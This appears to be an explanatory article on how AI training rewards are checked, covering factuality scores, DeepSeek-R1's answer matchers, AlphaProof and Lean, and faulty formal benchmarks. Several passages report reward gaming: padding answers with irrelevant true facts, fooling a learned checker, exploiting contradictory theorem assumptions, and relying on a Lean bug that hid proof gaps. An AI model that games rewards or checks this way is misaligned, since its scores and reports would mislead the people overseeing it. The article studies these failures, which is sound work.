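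SAFE combines precision with a form of recall. With $S$ supported claims and a target of $K$, recall is $S/K$, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $K = 20$, the long response still scores 0.85, but the short one falls to 0.18. With $K = 2$, the short response again scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.92. The choice of $K$ therefore determines how long a response should be to score well. *FactAlign* uses $K = 100$ and prompts models for as many details as possible.

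Counting claims doesn't show whether a response includes the important ones. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding a long list of her palaces would raise its recall without supplying that explanation.

Marking a whole response wrong if it contains any false claim favours short answers even more strongly. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a two-claim response passes 90% of the time and a 20-claim response only 36%.

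### Training on factuality scores

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward at Meta. The original software took about two minutes per response. By running the searches and model calls in parallel they cut this to under five seconds, which made it practical to score every attempt during training. Their reward for a well-formed response is

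$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The second term rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the response with one from the model as it was before training, mainly to catch irrelevant answers.

The paper adds 1 to $T$ to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes the incentive. The 20-claim response now gets 17/21, or 0.81, and the two-claim response gets 2/3, or 0.67. Starting from two correct claims, adding a third raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above two-thirds.

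They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to reason before answering. The results below are averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
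| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The same, plus relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) but not detail | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Detail was lost in the imitation stage, where the model learned to copy the most precise of ten responses to each prompt. The number of supported claims fell by a quarter. The GRPO runs raised it above its original level, perhaps partly because of the extra 1 in the denominator.

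The run with precision and detail rewards looks best by its factuality scores, but it had the lowest win rate. The model was adding true general statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore correctly accepted those facts, but it didn't check whether they were about Wildes.

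Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose that version, with no detail term, as their main model. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Even this model may have padded some answers, though. On Factory, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1% of the time.

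The evaluation was only partly independent of the training. The two used different models to extract and judge claims, but both followed VeriScore's procedure, so a weakness in that procedure could inflate both the reward and the test score. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they skipped human checks of the answers because of the cost.

Later work uses this reward as a baseline. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes its own method for long answers and compares it with two rewards. One combines VeriScore with detail and relevance. The other is simpler and gives each response a single pass-or-fail verdict after retrieving evidence.

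Some researchers have moved away from live checking because it is slow and requires many searches and tokens. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that FActScore needed about 52 searches and 56,000 input tokens each time it calculated a reward, and VeriScore needed 33 searches and more than 330,000 tokens. The paper's own method calculates rewards using trained reward models and checklists prepared in advance. This took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. But the method doesn't search for new evidence during training, so it relies on a reward model to judge any claim the checklists don't cover.

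## DeepSeek-R1: matching answers to mathematical answer keys

A program can check the answer to an algebra problem in a fraction of a second if it has the correct answer to compare it with. DeepSeek used this kind of check to reward correct answers when training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. The clearest test of the method was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from these rewards with no worked examples to imitate.

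### The reward and its results

The mathematics part of the training data had 26,000 exam and competition questions, each with an answer key containing a number, expression or equation. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the model had to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. An answer that matched the key scored 1, and any other answer scored 0.

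The model received a second, equally weighted reward for enclosing its reasoning in a pair of markers. Under GRPO, this reward stops affecting training once the model has learned the format, because all 16 attempts at a question then receive it.

DeepSeek tested the model on AIME 2024, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. During training, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. This stage of training included no examples of that behavior, but the base model's earlier training text included many worked solutions and some web pages of answers from OpenAI's models. The later training may have strengthened habits the base model already had.

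Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that other researchers were already trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, reported training a model with 4 billion parameters that scores 81.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favors newer models, because the 2024 questions have been public long enough to appear in their training text.

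### How a program compares two answers

If the answer key lists 1/3 and the model writes 12/36, a program that compares the two as strings of characters rejects the answer. Most matchers therefore extract the final answer, clean it (for example, by removing spaces, units and openings such as "x =") and then parse it into a tree of operations, in which 12/36 is a division with 12 and 36 as its inputs.

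The matcher can now compare the answers as mathematics. It may calculate both values and check that they agree within a small tolerance, or subtract one expression from the other and see whether the result simplifies to zero. SymPy, a Python algebra library that many matchers use, reduces 12/36 − 1/3 to 0, so the answer passes. The same approach can show that these two are equal, although they look quite different:

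$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 2 - \log 3} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3 - \ln 2}.$$

If any step fails, the matcher usually rejects the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a SymPy-based matcher treated $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and $-4in$ as different, because the letters were in a different order and the key had an upright "i". Mathematicians have proved that no program can always decide whether two expressions are equal if they can include functions such as sine and absolute value.

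Most failures have simpler causes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote stored answers in equivalent forms and gave them to four configurations of popular matchers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half the rewrites, so two teams could train on the same problems with the same software and reward different answers.

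Tolerances can cause the opposite error. The audit found a matcher that accepted answers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect, since 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much.

### False rejections in Big-Math

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a matcher is wrong when it rejects an answer. They had a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher, rejected 226,000 of the answers. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the key, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one.

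The 38% is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the matcher wrongly rejected just under 9% of them. If nearly all the rest were right and accepted, the matcher rejected about one correct answer in ten, close to the 14% that Huang and colleagues found for other matchers. They also found that false rejections become more common as the model in training gets stronger.

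The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. These examples come from the paper:

| Stored answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any odd number of participants | odd | wording |
| $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ | interval or inequality |
| $18.8^\circ$ | 18.8 | missing unit |
| $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ | form of the expression |
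| $600/7$ | 85.71 | exact or rounded |

Some teachers would mark the last answer wrong because 600/7 is 85.714… and a question may ask for the exact value. The 38.5% figure therefore depends partly on how much rounding people allow.

False rejections can train the model to copy the key's format. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, but two of those give an inequality where the key has an interval. The two right attempts that the matcher accepts get an advantage of +1.73. The two it rejects get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers, so the model learns to write intervals. This does little harm, but if all four right attempts give inequalities, the model learns nothing from the group. Early in one run, Prime Verifier accepted no attempts for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

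Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to review only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. This added about 6% to the cost of training. They trained two models with and without it, and got these scores:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
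| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

HardVerify-Math is the researchers' own set of 250 questions with answers that are hard to match. Without it, the average gain is only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers also chose training questions that had produced false rejections, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary set of questions. However, Prime Verifier graded the other three tests, and it may have rejected some right answers that training with TinyV had encouraged.

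Many developers avoid the problem by training only on questions whose answers are easy to match. This makes the rewards more accurate but leaves out other kinds of questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on 5,000 easy-to-match questions, compared with 58.6% after training on harder-to-match questions with the same imperfect matcher.

### Using a language model to compare answers

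Aggarwal and colleagues study answers that are especially hard to match, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. On Principia VerifyBench, their test of answer checkers, the popular matcher Math-Verify agreed with human labels on 5.95% of 168 answers. OpenAI's o3 agreed on 94.05%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 95.24%.

Math-Verify scored far below the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin because of how the researchers chose the answers. They picked 200 on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the two people agreed. Exactly one of Math-Verify and o3 is right about each of these, so their scores add up to 100%.

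The 5.95% therefore isn't Math-Verify's accuracy on ordinary answers. Suppose the two checkers disagree on 5% of all answers, o3 is right in 94% of those cases, and both are right on the rest. Math-Verify would then be correct on about 95.3% of all answers and o3 on about 99.7%.

The test does show that o3 is usually right when it and Math-Verify disagree about complicated answers. The published precision and recall also imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 of the 168 answers and wrongly rejected 70. So matchers can make both kinds of error on answers this complex, though the sample can't be used to estimate how often.

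Better evidence comes from training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different checkers. The researchers used two sets of problems: DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers, and their own Principia Collection, whose answers are all complex expressions. The table gives average scores over several tests of mathematics and science.

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
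|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-Verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker had little effect on training when the answers were mostly numbers, but a large effect when they were complex. General-Verifier, a small language model fine-tuned to compare answers, agreed with people on 82.7% of Principia VerifyBench, but using it to train another model on the complex answers made that model worse.

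Language models have a different weakness as checkers, because superficial features of a response can lead them to accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi find that model-based checkers tend to lean towards accepting answers, and that larger ones aren't reliably safer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own checker, but the model in training learned to fool it. They recommend using rules alone where rules rarely accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Elsewhere, they recommend adding a model, preferably one that classifies answers without writing out an assessment.

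TinyV combines rules with a model in this way. It reviews only the answers that the matcher rejects, so it can't correct the matcher's false acceptances, and it can add some of its own.

### Wrong answers in the key

In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors can be in a problem's wording or its stored answer, and either kind can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. As with ImageNet-Hard and SimpleQA, questions that are hard for models are often hard for people to check.

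Checking answers marked wrong can also reveal grading errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that were marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were right, because the key was incomplete or the matcher had failed to recognise them.

Some answer keys contain no human answers. For the Principia Collection, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and then answered each one eight times. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a problem if at least five of the eight answers agreed, and stored the majority answer. GPT-OSS-120B also judged whether the answers agreed. It sometimes judged that A equalled B and B equalled C, but that A didn't equal C, so the researchers wrote a procedure to resolve such cases.

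The key therefore records what GPT-OSS-120B usually answers. On the researchers' benchmark of problems from other sources, the model answers only 58% correctly. Requiring five matching answers removes many errors, but not those the model makes consistently.

Consistent errors can do more harm than typing mistakes, which usually just make the question useless for training. If one language model makes a mistake repeatedly, another may well make it too, and the key will reward it. The Principia keys were still useful, since training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2025, which has an official human key, from 10.2% to 24.0%.

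### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher gives full marks to a correct answer even when the method is nonsense, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* describes the hope that a model rewarded only for its answers will learn good intermediate steps too. This is plausible when sound reasoning is much more likely than a guess to produce the right answer.

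Multiple-choice questions weaken that link. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options. A model that guesses blindly in all 16 attempts at a four-option question will get about four right, and each of those will get a positive advantage.

Models can also use the options to work backwards. Aggarwal and colleagues gave models the same mathematics and engineering questions with and without options. Removing the options lowered o3's score from 69.1% to 57.2%, and that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 69.3% to 53.7%. Some drop is expected, since choosing an answer is easier than deriving one. But in one case they examined, Qwen3-235B found the right option by working backwards, and without the options it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong.

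They also wrote training problems on the same topics in three formats and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each. Its average score was 31.8% after training on complex expressions, 31.2% after training on numbers and 25.2% after training on multiple-choice questions. The model trained on multiple-choice questions scored lowest even on multiple-choice tests.

Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model can often find the right one by working out a few small cases and spotting a pattern, without proving that the pattern continues. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts graded models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks. The other models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, got less than 5%, even though several did well on AIME.

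The gap comes partly from bad reasoning and partly from the olympiad problems being harder than AIME's. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, but the result showed that high scores on final answers were poor evidence that a model could justify its answers.

Rewarding the steps requires someone or something to judge them, and people make mistakes in judging them too. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on individual solution steps, are wrong. DeepSeek left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

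The company returned to the problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains a language model to grade whole proofs. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for seriously flawed, and the grader received more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But it could receive full reward for giving a bad proof the right score while criticising a flaw that wasn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real, then used the grader's scores to reward a model for writing proofs. With a lot of computation per problem, the proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The grader can still be wrong, so developers who want a stricter check can require formal proofs, in which a program verifies every step.

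## AlphaProof: a proof checker as the source of reward

Google DeepMind (2024) took this stricter approach with AlphaProof, a system that learns to write proofs by reinforcement learning. Its reward comes from Lean, a proof assistant: software for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a machine can check step by step. Lean needs no answer key, but it checks the proof against a formal statement, and someone has to make sure that statement is correct.

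### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a small theorem in Lean with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h
  exact ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

Read aloud, the first line is "Let P and Q be statements, and let h be a proof of 'P and Q'. Then 'Q and P' holds." The second is "Split h into hp, a proof of P, and hq, a proof of Q." The third is "The pair hq, hp is exactly what we need."

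Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and many reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of it as a term (a piece of data) of that type. A term of type "Q and P" is a pair whose first part proves Q and whose second part proves P. If the last line gave the pair in its original order, Lean would reject it for the same reason it rejects text in place of a number. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

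Long terms are tedious to write by hand, so people mostly use tactics, which are small programs that build the term step by step. "Obtain" and "exact" are tactics, and others can complete a whole piece of algebra. After each one, Lean displays the known facts and the goals that remain. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term from scratch. (Kernels occasionally have bugs too, as the next section describes.)

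People can also leave a gap on purpose by writing "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it. Lean then gives a warning instead of an error. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean comes with three standard axioms, one of which makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Anyone can declare more, so a file can declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A careful check therefore also lists the axioms a proof uses.

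Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, counts more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines of code in the library. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses the problem that mathematicians cannot personally check every result they rely on.

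### Translating a million problems

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and a tree search (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). AlphaZero could start every chess game from the same position, but a prover needs a large supply of different statements to prove, and people had written very few in Lean.

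The team therefore used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on these and on further examples. The model then translated about a million problems, each in several ways, producing about 80 million formal statements. This took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the main training run that used the statements.

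To improve the translator, the team had it retranslate problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A version of AlphaProof with little computing power then tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one, and those it proved equivalent became new training examples. This test can pass a bad translation if the prover can prove both statements separately, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, even if they are about different things. Limiting the prover's computing power makes this less likely for hard problems but not for easy ones.

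Lean experts judged 60% of the finished translator's first attempts at translating 50 olympiad problems to be correct. Its accuracy was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Many of the 80 million statements therefore probably differ in meaning from the problems they came from.

Errors on this scale would ruin an answer key, but a mistranslated theorem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. If the translation makes the theorem false, AlphaProof can earn its reward by disproving it. Half of all training attempts were attempts at disproof, according to the supplementary information from Hubert and colleagues. A proof that Lean accepts is still a correct proof of the translated statement or its negation.

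Mistranslations can still waste time by making a problem trivial. The program that assigns problems limits this by favouring those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Once AlphaProof has proved a statement 12 times in a row, the program gives it a thousandth of the weight of a statement with mixed results. The program never assigns a disproved statement again.

### Searching for proofs

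AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads Lean's display of known facts and remaining goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The search tries the suggestions in Lean, discards any that cause errors, and explores the most promising results. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move and can keep extending the same search tree until it finds a proof or a disproof, or reaches its search limit.

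AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need four steps each, and another leaves one goal that needs seven steps and one that needs a single step. Both leave eight steps in total, but the scores for those steps are −4 and −7, so AlphaProof learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

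AlphaProof trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified. The network learns to suggest their tactics and to predict how many steps remain. Failed attempts have no effect on the network, whereas GRPO makes rejected attempts less likely. If Lean abandons a sound step because it takes too long, AlphaProof loses a useful example but doesn't learn to avoid the step.

During the search, the software uses placeholder axioms to set some goals aside while it works on others. A leftover placeholder could make an incomplete proof look finished, so the team ran the standard version of Lean on every completed proof and confirmed that each proof used only the three standard axioms.

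### Practising on variants of a hard problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and uses the most promising as starting points for more. This gives hundreds of thousands of variants per problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original problem, with the same rewards from Lean.

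The team tested AlphaProof on three sets of competition problems that experts had formalised by hand: the miniF2F benchmark of school problems, past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and problems from the Putnam university contest.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F, corrected version | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
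| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times the computing of the second and gains about 15 points on the IMO problems. Even then, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer realistic problems to practise on, though the subject may just be harder for it.

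At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. For these, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems after training for two to three days on variants of each, including one that only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

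The start-up Axiom Math reports that its newer prover, AxiomProver, scored 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam. AlphaProof's test set doesn't include that competition, so the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable. Peer-reviewed journals have begun to accept papers that pair an ordinary proof with a Lean proof from AxiomProver, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In October 2026, Axiom Math listed a Lean-checked result related to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved.

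### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

The equation a − b + b = a is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but it does not always hold for Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the result would be negative. If a = 2 and b = 3, then 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. Adding the assumption that b is no larger than a, or making a and b integers, makes the theorem true.

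*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports this mistake in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. One problem defines M as the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains all of M. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. Since N no longer contains 2, the theorem is false and the problem can't be solved.

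Contradictory assumptions have the opposite effect, making a theorem provable whatever its conclusion. Lean will accept a proof of "if x < 0 and x > 0, then 1 = 2". No number satisfies both assumptions, so there is no counterexample. Such a theorem is called vacuous.

An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, accidentally contained a vacuous theorem. The problem is about an endless word of a's and b's that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. The Lean version assumed that the word doesn't repeat after any smaller number of letters, including 0, but every word matches itself when shifted by 0 letters. A model used this contradiction to finish the proof in a few lines, without showing anything about the patterns the problem asks for. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, and CombiBench has since been corrected.

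Similarly, one theorem in FormalMath assumes that for every n, the terms of a sequence indexed by the divisors of n add up to $2^n$. The original problem covers only positive n, but the Lean version includes 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the assumption fails at n = 0, where the sum is 0 but $2^0$ is 1.

A translation can also leave out part of the question. A 1983 IMO problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal. Several widely used versions of miniF2F include only the inequality, so a prover gets full credit without finding the equality cases.

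Leaving out an assumption usually makes a theorem harder or false. One CombiBench problem asks for a proof that 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. Its first Lean version didn't require the points to be different, so they could all be in the same place and have only one midpoint.

### Counting the defects

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote software to look for such faults in five benchmarks. They checked 13 published versions with about 10,000 problems in total, many of which appear in more than one version. The "proven" column counts findings for which the software produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault.

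| Benchmark and version | Problems | All findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

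Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, for example where the software couldn't show that a divisor isn't zero. When the researchers checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 42 were real problems. Half of the proven faults are extra axioms in ProverBench that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The software also found counterexamples to 79 theorems, again counting repeated problems separately.

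The software cannot detect when a translation drops part of a question, so the 398 proven faults don't include most errors of meaning. Language models can look for these errors but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

People can disagree about such faults too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault a ProofNet exercise because it omits the textbook's condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. But the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, so the Lean version is still provable and is more general than the textbook's.

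### What the defects do to scores and training

Unprovable statements lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven faults and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and the provers they tested did worse on ProofNet after its weakened statements were repaired.

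The two effects can offset each other, which hides both. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound problems, ten impossible ones and ten that any prover can solve. A prover that solves half the sound problems scores 50%, the same as its true rate. But a prover that solves 20% of them scores 26%, and one that solves 80% scores 74%, so the benchmark reduces a 60-point gap to 48 points.

In training, an impossible statement mostly wastes compute, and AlphaProof recovers some of it by looking for disproofs. Training on a vacuous statement can give the model an unwanted habit. If one attempt in eight finds the contradiction and the others try to prove the intended theorem and fail, GRPO rewards only the one that succeeded. The model learns to look for flaws in the assumptions, which is useful for checking benchmarks but not for solving the problems.

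Software around the kernel can also reward a proof that the kernel never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean that could let the "apply?" tactic leave a gap without the usual warning. Benchmark files that use "sorry" in place of missing proofs create another risk, because Lean lets later code cite the unproved statements as if they were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a newer keyword, "proof_wanted", which states a theorem without making it available for use.

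Translation errors also matter when developers use Lean to check ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates an answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed this check were correct.

A surprisingly easy proof can reveal that a problem was badly translated into Lean. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

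### What Lean can state

Lean can't check a theorem until someone has defined the objects in it. The AlphaProof team left out olympiad geometry because Mathlib wasn't well suited to it. De Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. But a definition is of little use without basic theorems about it, and proving those takes time. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof by hand takes days or weeks, even when Lean already has every definition the proof needs.

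AI systems are now writing such libraries much faster. Meta (2026) reports a machine-written library of 500,000 lines of Lean, based on 26 textbooks. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom Math has formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields. The result has about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page, and is about seven times as long as Mathlib. One of the company's researchers said algebraic geometry had been a "black hole" in formalised mathematics until then.

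Such libraries could greatly increase coverage, because every new definition lets people and models state more theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says machine-written Lean is now robust enough to build on. He was commenting on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

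But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by the word. A wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even if all the proofs are valid. Few people will read 16 million lines, but a reviewer could start with the definitions and main theorems and rely on the kernel to check the proofs. Mehta's article relies on Axiom's account and mentions no outside review of the definitions. Meta's listed next steps include working with Lean experts on checking faithfulness.

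Sometimes mathematicians haven't agreed on a definition. In his blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University discusses a Lean proof that a simple model of particles is a quantum field theory. Quantum field theory has no accepted definition, so the researchers chose one based on probability. Woit argues that nearly all the work went into meeting that definition, and that an older one would have made the proof much easier. He also argues that the chosen definition doesn't fit the theories physicists use to describe the fundamental forces.

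## Four machine-checked claims of 2026 and what the checks left out

In 2026, Lean accepted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a long-sought result about fluids. It also accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug in the kernel. The reliability of such a verdict depends on its trusted base, which is everything that has to be correct for the verdict to mean what people think it means. For a proof, this includes the formal statement and the checking software. For a program with a proof of correctness, it also includes the compiler and any other software the program needs to run.

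### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann suggested that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

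The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint (2026) reported. Nobody could have read the code in that time, but a machine can check it much faster. Lean's official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and times proof checkers. At the same rate per line, 17 million lines would take a little over four hours.

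Lean will check whatever theorem a file states, so people also had to confirm that this one was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

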